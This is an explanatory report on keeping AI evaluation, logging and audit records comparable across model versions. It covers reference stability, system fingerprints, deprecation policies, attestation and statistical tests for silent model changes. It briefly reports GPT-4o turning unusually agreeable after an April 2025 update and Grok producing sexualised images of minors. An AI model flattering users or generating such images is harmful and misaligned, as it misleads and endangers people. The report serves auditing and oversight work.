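# Keeping evaluation, logging and audit interfaces stable across AI model versions

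## Interfaces, internals and what it means to keep a record comparable

Companies, governments and researchers test AI models, log what the models do in use, and sometimes bring in outside auditors to check a developer's claims. Much of the value of the resulting records comes from comparing them. Someone may want to know whether this year's version of a model refuses dangerous requests more often than last year's, or whether a fault an operator logged in March persists in November. But developers release new versions every few months, and a new version can differ from the old one in almost every part.

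Engineers usually handle this kind of problem with a stable interface. An interface is the agreed set of inputs, outputs and record fields through which people test, log or audit a system. The internals are everything behind it. Engineers hope that if the interface stays the same, the internals can change freely and the records will still be comparable. How well this works depends on exactly what stays the same.

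### Information hiding

The classic statement of the idea comes from software engineering. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) asked how to divide a program into parts, or modules, so that changing one does not force changes to the rest. His example was a small indexing program that takes lines of text, produces every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order.

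In the conventional design, each module is a step in the processing (read, rotate, sort, print), and the modules share one table in memory, where the reading module packs four characters into each machine word. Changing this to one character per machine word requires changing every module. In the design that Parnas preferred, a single module stores the lines, and the others can access them only through a few calls. The call CHAR(r,w,c), for example, returns character number c of word number w in line number r. The programmer responsible for that module can pack the characters differently, or move some of the lines out of main memory, without changing any other module. Parnas called this principle information hiding, because each module hides some design decision from all the others.

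CHAR works under any storage scheme because its specification refers to positions in the text, such as "the third letter of the second word", and not to locations in memory. A specification can also fix too much. Parnas criticised his own rotation module because he had specified the order in which it delivers the rotations. The rest of the program did not need that order, and fixing it ruled out a version that produced the rotations already alphabetised. A test protocol that requires every model to run at one particular setting has the same weakness, because it fails as soon as a developer withdraws that setting.

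### The evaluation, logging and audit interfaces

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. These pieces are called tokens, typically words or parts of words, and the tokenizer cuts text into them. The model's weights are numbers, often many billions of them, set during training, that stay fixed while the model runs. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes from the weights and a particular input to produce each new token. Most outsiders use a large model through a hosted API, sending requests over the internet to a provider's servers and getting the output back without holding the weights.

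The evaluation interface connects a tester to the model. The tester uses it to supply test items, instructions, settings and any tools the model may use (outside programs, such as a search engine, that the model can call), and to receive the model's outputs for scoring.

The logging interface passes records from the operator of a system in use to whoever later investigates what happened. A useful record includes what came in, what the system did, when, and under which configuration, meaning everything that can affect the system's behaviour. Testers who forget to save something can often rerun the test if the old model is still available, but investigators usually can't rerun the events they are studying, so they can't recover a field the operator left out.

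The audit interface carries the most information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes audits in which independent experts use deep access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims. The developer would give the auditor access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff, in proportion to the audit's scope and the level of assurance it aims for. The auditor would report its conclusions in full to the company's board and executives, and in summarised or redacted form to outsiders. Brundage and colleagues want the conclusions to state explicitly the conditions under which they remain valid, because a finding that was accurate when it was made can mislead within days or weeks.

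### What changes behind the interface

According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026), a hosted model includes, besides its weights, the system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's text), the retrieval of outside documents, the filters against misuse, the sampling settings, the serving software and the hardware. Providers update these parts on their own schedules, often without changing the model's public name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main models, and users noticed that it had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, and Ristea and Mavroudis point out that anyone with test results from shortly before the update could not tell whether those results still applied to the model. Two users can also get different configurations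 at the same moment, for example when a provider tests a change on some accounts or in some regions.

Even an openly announced new version can differ from its predecessor at every layer. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a new tokenizer that turns the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the content. The software developer Willison wrote in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* that, as far as he could tell, it was the first Claude model to change the tokenizer. A document that used to take 100,000 tokens may now take 135,000, which affects every limit, price or average based on tokens.

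Available settings also change between model versions. Test protocols commonly specify temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many companies' models, ignores temperature and two related settings for Claude Opus 4.7. A tester can therefore request temperature zero through the gateway and get a normal-looking answer that the setting did not affect. For a later model, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* advises customers to omit the same settings, and some values produce an error.

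The difference between loud and silent changes matters a lot when comparing records. Suppose a tester has a program written for Claude Opus 5 and changes only the model name, to Claude Opus 5.5. The table is based on the list of differences in Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*.

| What the old program does | What happens on Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|
| Switches off the model's reasoning before the answer | Error |
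| Forces the model to call a tool | Error |
| Omits the effort setting, which controls how deeply the model reasons | No error; the request runs at medium effort, where Opus 5 ran at high |
| Sets the same effort level as before | No error; the model tends to reason more per turn |
| Collects the short notes the model writes between tool calls | No error; the notes arrive in reasoning blocks, whose text is empty by default |
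| Sends a request that the added biology filter declines | No error; the response carries a refusal marker |

The two errors do the least damage because the tester notices them at once. The cases in the remaining rows produce results that look complete. If the score drops, the cause could be a weaker model, a lower default effort, or refusals that the scoring program counted as wrong answers, and the tester can't tell which from the score alone.

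Old conversations can lose their stored reasoning when they are replayed. Claude Fable 5.2 can use the reasoning blocks of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on some platforms, but Fable 5.1 cannot use those of Fable 5.2. When a conversation moves from Fable 5.2 to Fable 5.1, the API drops the blocks and the request still succeeds, according to Anthropic's migration guide. Fable 5.2's blocks also work only in the account that produced them or in one linked to it, so an auditor who replays a customer's saved conversation from a separate account runs it without the original reasoning. On some platforms, the API can list the dropped blocks, but only if the caller turns that option on.

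### Stability of format, of reference and of meaning

People may mean any of three properties when they call an interface stable, and a record can have one without the others.

A format is stable when records keep the same fields and each field keeps the same type of content. A program can check this against a schema, which formally specifies the fields and their types. Stability breaks if, for example, the model still writes the notes between tool calls but they appear in a different field, so a program that reads the old field finds nothing.

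Stability of reference means that an identifier keeps leading to the same system. Ristea and Mavroudis define this formally. Let *r* be the mechanism that maps an identifier *i*, such as a model name, to a configuration. The reference is stable over a context *C* if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same configuration for every observation *c* in *C*. The context might be a period of time, a jurisdiction, a group of users or a combination of these, so a name that is stable for one afternoon in one country may not be stable for a year across several. A hash, a short code computed from the exact contents of a file, is stable over much wider contexts. In the GPT-4o episode, the response format could have stayed identical while the reference failed.

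Stability of meaning requires that a field measure the same thing in both records. A log from Claude Opus 4.6 and one from 4.7 can each name the model correctly and give the input length as a whole number of tokens, so that format and reference are both in order. Yet for the same text, the second number may be a third larger because the token is no longer the same unit. Similarly, "high" is still a valid effort setting on Opus 5.5, but it goes with more reasoning than it did on Opus 5.

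A schema is not enough to answer this last question, because two fields can have the same name and type but hold different quantities. Somebody has to define the quantity in terms that do not depend on the system's internals, as Parnas did for CHAR.

### The vehicle event data recorder

Regulators have done that work for cars. An event data recorder is a device or function in a vehicle that stores data from the seconds before and during a crash, for investigators to retrieve afterwards. In 2006 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety regulator, established a rule for these recorders, Part 563 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations (49 CFR Part 563). The rule applies only to light vehicles whose makers choose to install a recorder. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) estimates that 99.5% of light vehicles of model year 2021 have a recorder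 that complies. Each one must record the same 15 data elements.

NHTSA's rule, *Event Data Recorders* (2023), sets a range, an accuracy and a resolution for these elements. Recorders must report speed from 0 to 200 km/h in steps of 1 km/h, accurate to within 1 km/h, and must report the brake as either on or off. Manufacturers must also make sure that a tool for retrieving the data is on the market within 90 days of a vehicle's first sale. Reference is hardly an issue, since the investigator takes the data from the wrecked car itself.

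The definition of speed is a small example of information hiding. It defines speed as the value indicated by a subsystem that the manufacturer designates and that is meant to measure how fast the vehicle is travelling over the ground. The manufacturer can choose the sensors, rewrite the software and replace every chip from one model year to the next, and the recorded number will still mean kilometres per hour over the ground. An investigator can also check that number against evidence outside the recorder, such as camera footage or skid marks. If a wheel sensor misreads while the car is sliding, the reading is an error because it differs from the car's true speed.

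"Engine RPM" was harder to define, because an electric car has no crankshaft. NHTSA therefore defines it as revolutions of the crankshaft for vehicles with combustion engines, and as revolutions of the motor shaft where it enters the gearbox for vehicles that do not run entirely on combustion. The field's name, range and accuracy are the same for both, but what it measures depends on the vehicle. Anyone comparing the two kinds of car needs to know this, and can find it in NHTSA's definition.

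The rule has also survived a revision of its format. In its 2024 amendment, NHTSA lengthened the record of speed and several other elements from 5 seconds before the crash, at two readings a second, to 20 seconds at ten a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) then postponed the change and spread it over several years. A quarter of a large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles must comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031. Old and new recorders will therefore be on the road together for a long time. But because a reading of 80 km/h means the same in both, an investigator can take the last five seconds of a new record, keep every fifth reading, and have something very close to what an old recorder would have stored.

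Some of what people record about AI models is nearly as easy to compare across versions as speed is across cars. The time of a request, the text of an answer and the fact that an agent deleted a file all have a meaning outside the model. Token counts, effort levels and refusal categories are harder to compare because they depend on definitions that the developer can change, though a careful developer can publish the changes so that others can adjust for them.

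No specification defines what a model's activations mean. An auditor might receive them correctly formatted, say as a list of several thousand numbers for every token, and know exactly which model produced them, but still not know what the 412th number stands for. The developer never assigned it a meaning. Training produced an arrangement of numbers that improved the model's output, and the next version may carry the same information in a different arrangement. In terms of the index program, the auditor has the packed memory words but no CHAR function. Researchers try to supply the missing function with a probe, a small classifier that learns to read some property from the activations, but they have to fit it to a particular model and then test how well it works there.

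## Identifying exactly which system was tested

To compare two results, a reader must know which system each one describes. Someone who tests a hosted model can identify it only from its name, its responses, and whatever the provider chooses to publish. Programmers solved most of this problem for ordinary software long ago.

### How ordinary software fixes a reference

Their strongest tool is the content hash. Changing one character of a file changes its hash, so two people who compute the same hash can be confident that they hold the same file. Git, which most programmers use to record the history of their code, names every saved state of a project (a commit) by a hash of its contents. It also allows readable names, called branches and tags. A branch moves along to each new commit. A tag by convention stays on one commit, usually a release, but people can move or delete it. It is therefore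 less reliable than a commit hash, which is stable by construction, as Ristea and Mavroudis put it.

Most programs also depend on packages that other people publish. A package name and version number normally lead to one published file, but in 2016 the removal of a small package called left-pad from the npm registry broke thousands of builds. Package managers can record the exact version of every package a program uses in a lockfile and check each download against a hash. Security reports also use package names and versions. The public record CVE-2021-44228, for example, describes a flaw in the logging library Log4j and lists the affected versions. An administrator can compare that list with the installed version to see whether the warning applies.

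For hosted models, an alias such as gpt-4.1 works like a Git branch, and a dated snapshot such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 works like a tag. Customers get no equivalent of a commit hash. The provider assembles the configuration when a request arrives, and customers can't inspect its parts. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, explain why a lockfile wouldn't solve this. A lockfile records which version the user wants, but enforcing it requires either a neutral registry that cannot rewrite history or a local copy of the model, and users of closed models typically have neither.

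### Bound and unbound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis give a formal condition for when a claim is still attached to a system. Let *I* be the set of identifiers and *S* the set of possible configurations. A resolution is a mapping

*r*: *I* → *S* ∪ {⊥}

where ⊥ means that the identifier leads nowhere. They write stable(*r*, *i*, *C*) for referential stability, as defined above. A claim about the system named *i*, meant for use in the context *C*, is bound if

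stable(*r*, *i*, *C*) and *r*(*i*) ≠ ⊥.

The name has to lead to the same configuration at every time, in every place and for every account where people will rely on the claim, and that configuration has to still be available. The second condition matters because a retired name can be stable only in the sense that every request returns the same error.

A claim about a model may still be true even if it isn't tied to an exact configuration. Suppose a tester reports that a named model refuses 98% of dangerous requests. The tester is claiming that some configuration refused 98% of them in the test, and also that people who use that model name now get the same configuration. Careful test design supports only the first claim.

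In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's model Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem. Without knowing both versions, a regulator cannot compare them to check the fix.

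### The system_fingerprint test

In 2023 OpenAI began returning a short code called system_fingerprint with its responses, which gave customers a more precise identifier than a name. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) describes the code as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration options. The code would change whenever the customer changed the request settings, or when OpenAI updated the numerical configuration of its servers, which might happen "a few times a year".

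Ristea and Mavroudis checked whether the code works as a stable reference. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they sent one fixed prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names, in batches of 100, for a total of 69,600 requests. They fixed the temperature at zero and also fixed the seed, a number that sets the starting point for random choices. All requests came from one US account at one datacentre address. They deliberately varied only the time, so they attribute any change in the code to OpenAI's side.

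| Model name | Share of the commonest code | Distinct codes |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 (alias) | 7.2% | 223 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4o (alias) | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |

Even the steadiest snapshot returned 37 codes in two months, far more than a few updates a year would produce. Many of the codes were probably in use at the same time. An earlier thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, reports up to half a dozen codes from a hundred consecutive identical calls, which suggests that requests go to servers with different configurations. The serving configuration behind a pinned name therefore varies between requests as well as over time.

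The alias gpt-4o shared 121 codes with the August 2024 snapshot, or 94% of that snapshot's codes, which fits OpenAI's statement that the alias pointed to that snapshot. The other two GPT-4o snapshots shared no codes with any other name. A tester with a large enough batch could have used the codes to work out which snapshot an alias pointed to, but not to confirm that the snapshot had stayed the same since the previous month.

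The test does not show that the models' behaviour changed. Ristea and Mavroudis counted codes and did not compare answers, and OpenAI has not published exactly what a code covers. A new code could reflect new weights, or a patch that affects nothing a tester would measure. Ristea and Mavroudis say a reference fails only when the name leads to "materially different" configurations, and the codes alone can't show whether that happened.

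A matching fingerprint is also weak evidence that two tests used the same system. In a 2023 demonstration by OpenAI, five requests with the same seed, the same fingerprint and a temperature of zero produced four different texts.

Testers are now losing even this signal. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for the older of its two main text APIs, marks system_fingerprint and seed as deprecated, which means OpenAI advises against using them and may remove them. The newer Responses API has no fingerprint field, as Ristea and Mavroudis note, and a user in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* found no way to set a seed there either. OpenAI has also scheduled the four tested snapshots to shut down, one on 23 October 2026 and the other three on 14 January 2027, after which nobody will be able to repeat the experiment on them through the standard API.

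### Version drift and product drift

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, distinguishes two ways a provider can undermine an old result. In version drift, the name still refers to the same model, but the provider serves that model differently, for example by changing the infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces the model, retires it, or redirects its name to another model.

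Version drift and product drift both occurred in 2026. On 1 July, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights, which is version drift. On 8 October, Google began redirecting requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, which is product drift. Google announced the redirect in its changelog, but according to Facchini, the model's response does not disclose it. A test program that still requested gemini-3.7-flash would have kept running and collected results for a different model.

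Testers can usually look up when product drift happened, but they often can't for version drift. Facchini found a general statement from OpenAI that its infrastructure changes a few times a year, but no list of the changes.

The distinction also depends on what the provider counts as the same model. OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's sudden agreeableness in April 2025 to a training update, so the change went beyond how it served the model, but it continued to treat the updated model as GPT-4o. The episode fits neither definition neatly, and an outsider who knew only the model's name could not have classified it.

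### Notice periods, redirects and contracts

To find out what providers promise, Facchini collected 43 passages from the public documentation, policies and terms of five model providers and of Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models. All the pages were accessed on 29 October 2026. Facchini coded the passages alone, with help from a language model, so there is no second person's coding to compare against, but most of the findings are plain statements that anyone can look up.

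| Provider or host | Minimum notice in its documentation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; about 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4.1: 3 months |
| Google | None for stable models; 2 weeks for previews | Gemini 2.0 Flash: about 3.5 months |
| Mistral | 6 months for generally available models; otherwise 1 month | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirects | DeepSeek-V3.1: only a removal date |
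| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: no retirement before 1 September 2027 |

Facchini could compare promised and actual notice in two cases, OpenAI's and Mistral's, and both companies gave half of what they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but Facchini found no stated reason for the short notice on GPT-4.1.

OpenAI's page from November 2026 confirms the dates for GPT-4.1 and puts two GPT-4o snapshots on the same three-month schedule. It also shows how easily a provider can change its notice policy. In August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* reserved the three-month notice period for specialised variants, such as versions for chat or coding, and did not mention image models. The image model gpt-image-1.5 had received six months' notice in June. By November, OpenAI had added image generation models to the three-month group, and on 10 November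 it gave gpt-image-2 exactly three months' notice.

Facchini found no clause in any of the contracts that guarantees a particular model will stay the same or that the provider will announce changes, and in every one the provider reserves the right to change or discontinue the service. Anthropic's 60-day notice period, for instance, is in its documentation but not in its commercial terms. Facchini read only public terms, so contracts negotiated with large customers may differ.

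Retirement dates can also depend on who hosts the model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* tells customers on cloud platforms to check which dates apply to them. In July 2025 Microsoft promised at least 60 days' notice for the generally available OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, compared with six months in OpenAI's current policy.

A pinned model name does not fully identify the system tested. Four of the six companies offer pinned names, and Facchini found that only Anthropic promises without restrictions that a pinned model will stay fixed. Even that promise excludes the infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. This is a large exclusion for a test of how often a model refuses dangerous requests, because a filter may block a request that the model would have answered.

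Outside testers also usually can't rerun an old test once a model is retired. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights for the long term and hopes to make past models available again one day, but outside testers can't use the preserved weights in the meantime. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. It also publishes an optional machine-readable shutdown date for each model, so a tester can check for it automatically and run the old and new models side by side while both still work.

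### Three ways to pin down the system

The easiest measure is to log the model name in both the request and the response for every call, which requires little beyond storage. Testers can then detect a redirect if the provider reports the new name, but they have to trust the provider's label and can't use it to detect version drift.

In Facchini's own study, the first round of tests, in September 2025, did not log the model name given in the response. A year later, Facchini had to identify the models from the old test code and billing records. The token totals in those records matched to within a few per cent for three of the models. For GPT-4.1, OpenAI's usage history no longer went back far enough, so Facchini had only the code.

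If the developer has released the weights, testers can avoid most of this dependence by holding the weights themselves. They can hash the files, keep them indefinitely and decide when anything changes. But they have to pay for the hardware and staff to run the model, which is a serious expense for the largest models.

A hash of the weights also can't show how a model was made, so the tester has to trust the developer's account. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that two runs of the same training procedure produce different weights, so nobody can retrain a model and compare hashes, as programmers can when they rebuild a program from its source. If an attacker plants a hidden fault during training, the resulting file still has a valid hash.

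The weights are only part of the configuration. Many operators quantize the weights, storing them at lower numerical precision to save memory, which can measurably reduce accuracy. The serving program and the graphics driver can also alter the numbers the model computes. A LoRA adapter, a small file of extra weights, needs the exact base model it was trained on. A search index likewise works only with the model that converted its documents into numbers. Cesarano and Monperrus want a lockfile for AI systems that would record all these pairings, because today no tool enforces them and a mismatch often produces no error.

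The provider of a closed model can attest to its configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a scheme based on a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor whose contents the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The provider runs the model inside it and commits to the weights and serving configuration at the start. The hardware issues a report that ties this commitment to a signing key, and the system signs its answers with that key. An auditor who kept the report from the original test can check whether a later answer came from the same configuration without seeing the weights.

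The auditor has to trust the provider to set up the environment correctly and operate it honestly. After that, the provider cannot tamper with the signed answers undetected unless it controls the whole attestation system. Commercial use would need suitable hardware, a lot of engineering, and a key-management system that does not yet exist for AI services. Outsiders cannot impose any of this without the provider's cooperation.

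Even with attestation, an auditor would still need to use judgement, because any change to the attested configuration produces a new report. If a pinned model rotates through configurations as often as the fingerprints suggest, the auditor could receive dozens of valid reports in two months and would need a rule for which differences matter. The provider and the auditor could agree on acceptable configurations in advance, but they would then have to test them or argue that they are equivalent.

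A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it used a model with a given hash, or that it kept certain settings within limits, without revealing the model. The auditor relies on cryptography instead of trusting the hardware, but still has to know that the hash belongs to the tested model. Producing a proof takes far more computation than running the model, and researchers are working to reduce this. A proof also covers only the computation that the provider includes in it. If a safety filter runs outside that computation, the provider can change the filter and the proof will still be valid.

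Testers who cannot get a model's weights or an attestation can compare its behaviour over time. This gives statistical evidence of a change but does not prove the model's identity.

### A worked identity record

Whichever route a tester takes, they need to record what they knew about the system alongside the result. The table below is an invented record of a refusal test run on gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 through OpenAI's older API on 1 December 2026. Its entries follow the fields that this API offers. The last column separates what the tester controlled from what only the provider could know.

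| Component | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested name | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, a snapshot | Tester's log |
| Served name | The name in each response, stored call by call | Provider's label |
| Provider and host | OpenAI, direct access, no cloud reseller or gateway | Tester's log |
| Access path | Chat Completions API; account; region | Tester's log |
| Time | Start and end of every call, in UTC | Tester's log |
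| Weights | Unknown; no hash available | None |
| Tokenizer | Input-token count for one fixed reference text | Provider's count |
| System prompt | Full text and hash of the tester's prompt; any hidden provider prompt unknown | Tester's file; none for the hidden part |
| Retrieval and tools | None | Tester's log |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0; seed 123; output limit 500 tokens; all others marked "provider default" | Tester's log |
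| Safety filters | None on the tester's side; the provider's unknown | Tester's log; none for the provider's |
| Serving software and hardware | Unknown; every system_fingerprint value with its count; requested and served service tier | Provider's labels |
| Test materials | Hash of the file with all prompts as sent; commit hash of the test program | Tester's files |
| Provider documents | Saved copies of the changelog and deprecation page; shutdown date 14 January 2027 | Provider's statements |
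| Attestation | None | None |
| Context of the claim | This account and region, 1 December 2026 | Tester's judgement |

The service tier has its own field because OpenAI may process a request in a different tier from the one the customer requested. The tester should record "provider default" explicitly because a default can change while the test program stays the same. The tester should also write "unknown" rather than leave a field empty, so that a later reader can distinguish details nobody could see from details the tester forgot to record.

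With these entries, the tester can report how the service answered under that name, from that account, on that day. To extend the claim to January, the tester would have to assume that nothing important changed in the parts marked unknown. For an open-weight model on the tester's own machines, the entries would cover the weight files, any adapter, the quantization method, the tokenizer file, the serving program, the graphics driver and the type of chip, mostly as hashes and version numbers. Another laboratory could then rebuild the same system years later, if it could still find hardware that runs it.

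## Detecting a change behind an unchanged model name

The identity record above lists the weights, the provider's safety filters and the serving software as "unknown". According to *Silent Updates* (2026), the system described in a company's compliance documents may therefore not be the one its customers get. A tester who can't inspect those parts can still resend the same prompts and check whether the answers have changed.

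A hosted model often answers the same prompt differently twice in the same minute, so comparing one old answer with one new answer doesn't work. The tester instead needs a two-sample test, which checks whether the answers collected now come from the same probability distribution as those collected at the audit. Let *P* be the distribution of outputs at the audit and *Q* the distribution now, for the same prompts and settings. The tester starts from the hypothesis that *P* = *Q*, measures how far apart the two samples are, and calculates the p-value, which is how often chance alone would put them at least that far apart. If the p-value falls below a threshold chosen in advance, often 0.05, the tester declares a change. The threshold is also the rate of false alarms that the tester accepts. The power of the test is the share of real changes it catches.

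The auditor has to collect the first sample while the audited configuration is still in service.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Most of the variation is deliberate. For each new token, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the server picks token *i* with probability

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

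Lowering the temperature *T* moves probability towards the highest-scoring token. At *T* = 0 the server takes that token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

An unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt even when random sampling is turned off. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to rounding. Computers store the numbers in a model's calculations with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other customers' traffic slightly shifts the logits, the scores the model gives each possible next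 token. The shift is usually harmless, but when two tokens have almost the same score, it can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

A forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a thousand identical runs produced 80 different completions in the company's own test. After the company rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all thousand completions were identical, but the job took 42 seconds instead of 26. Providers may also send successive requests to different kinds of chip, which is another source of small differences.

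### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied the two-sample test to whole passages of text. For two completions *y* and *y*′ of the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token:

*k*(*y*, *y*′) = Σᵢ 1{*y*ᵢ = *y*′ᵢ}.

They then compare the average of *k* for pairs within each sample with its average for pairs that take one completion from each:

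distance = (average within *P*) + (average within *Q*) − 2 × (average across *P* and *Q*).

If nothing has changed, two completions from different samples are about as similar as two from the same sample, and the distance is close to zero. After a change, completions from different samples share fewer tokens, so the distance grows. To get a p-value, the tester can shuffle the completions between the two samples many times and count how often the shuffled data produce a distance at least as large as the original one.

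In the main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that asked for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage, with about ten completions of up to 50 tokens for each. They altered the models by quantizing the weights or by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that makes the text recognisable later. The test's median power, or probability of detecting a real change, was 77.4%. It was much weaker at telling 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones, but it detected fine-tuning (further training on new examples) more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the new examples were computer code. A tester therefore doesn't need to guess what kind of change the provider might make.

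In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each one provider's version of one of four Llama models. Meta has published the weights of these models, so the researchers could run the originals themselves. They flagged an endpoint only if its output differed from that of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions, and they flagged 11 of the 31. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from the original in its output about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

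Testers who hold the weights can also compare the API with their own copy of the model. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method by Zhu and colleagues, who take one completion from the API and typically 100 from their copy, then check where the API's token ranks in the copy's probability distribution. If both run the same model, the ranks spread evenly. Testers of a closed model have no copy, so they must rely on an older sample from the same API.

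An audit that costs a dollar becomes expensive if it runs every hour, at $8,760 a year. The volunteer project DailyBench ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Log probability tracking

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs fewer requests because it uses more of the information in each response. Along with the chosen token, some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely candidates, usually between 5 and 20 of them. If an update raises a token's probability from 30% to 35%, a handful of requests with log probabilities may be enough to detect the change reliably. A tester who only counts how often the token appears would need well over a thousand requests before the update and as many after it.

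The procedure has five steps:

1. At the audit, send the prompt "x" *N* times, requesting one token of output and its log probabilities.
2. Do the same later.
3. List every token that appears in any response. Where a response omits one of them, fill the gap with the lowest log probability in that response, since the true value cannot be higher.
4. For each token *i*, compute its average log probability at the audit, *a*ᵢ, and its average now, *b*ᵢ.
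5. Average the absolute differences over all *n* tokens:

*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|.

The numbers in this example are invented. The API returns two tokens, and the tester sends three requests on each occasion.

| Response | "The" | "I" |
|---|---|---|
| Audit, request 1 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Audit, request 2 | −0.52 | −1.18 |
| Audit, request 3 | −0.51 | −1.22 |
| **Audit average** | **−0.51** | **−1.20** |
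| Now, request 1 | −0.60 | −1.05 |
| Now, request 2 | −0.58 | −1.07 |
| Now, request 3 | −0.62 | −1.03 |
| **Average now** | **−0.60** | **−1.05** |

The differences are 0.09 and 0.15, so *S* = (0.09 + 0.15)/2 = 0.12. The probability of "The" has fallen from about 60% to 55%, and the probability of "I" has risen from about 30% to 35%.

The tester runs a permutation test to check whether chance could explain an *S* of 0.12. If nothing has changed, the labels "audit" and "now" are arbitrary, and all 20 ways of assigning them to the six responses, three each, are equally likely. Only the actual assignment and the same one with the labels swapped give an *S* of 0.12, while the other 18 give at most about 0.06. The p-value is therefore 2/20 = 0.1.

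Three old and three new responses are too few, because the p-value is above 0.05 even when the old and new values don't overlap at all, so the tester can't declare a change. Chauvin and colleagues used ten of each in their experiments. Twenty responses can be divided into two groups of ten in 184,756 ways, and an equally clean separation would give a p-value of about 0.00001. With that many divisions, a program tries a random selection of them.

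To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. They took five small open-weight models and made 58 altered versions of each by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding random noise. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher change score when comparing the original model with an altered version than when comparing the original with itself. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The two rival methods were Model Equality Testing and a method that repeatedly asked 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice test, and compared the accuracy on each question.

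| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. The costs assume one request per prompt every hour at GPT-4.1's prices. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which changes the model far less than ordinary fine-tuning with the same number of steps.

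Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 real endpoints hourly for more than four months. In the table, "combined years" is the tracking time summed across each provider's endpoints.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per year | Endpoints | Combined years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
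| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0.0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0.0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 involved open-weight models, whose users might have expected more stability. The researchers asked some providers about the earlier cases. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Nobody outside the companies can therefore check how many of the suspected changes were real.

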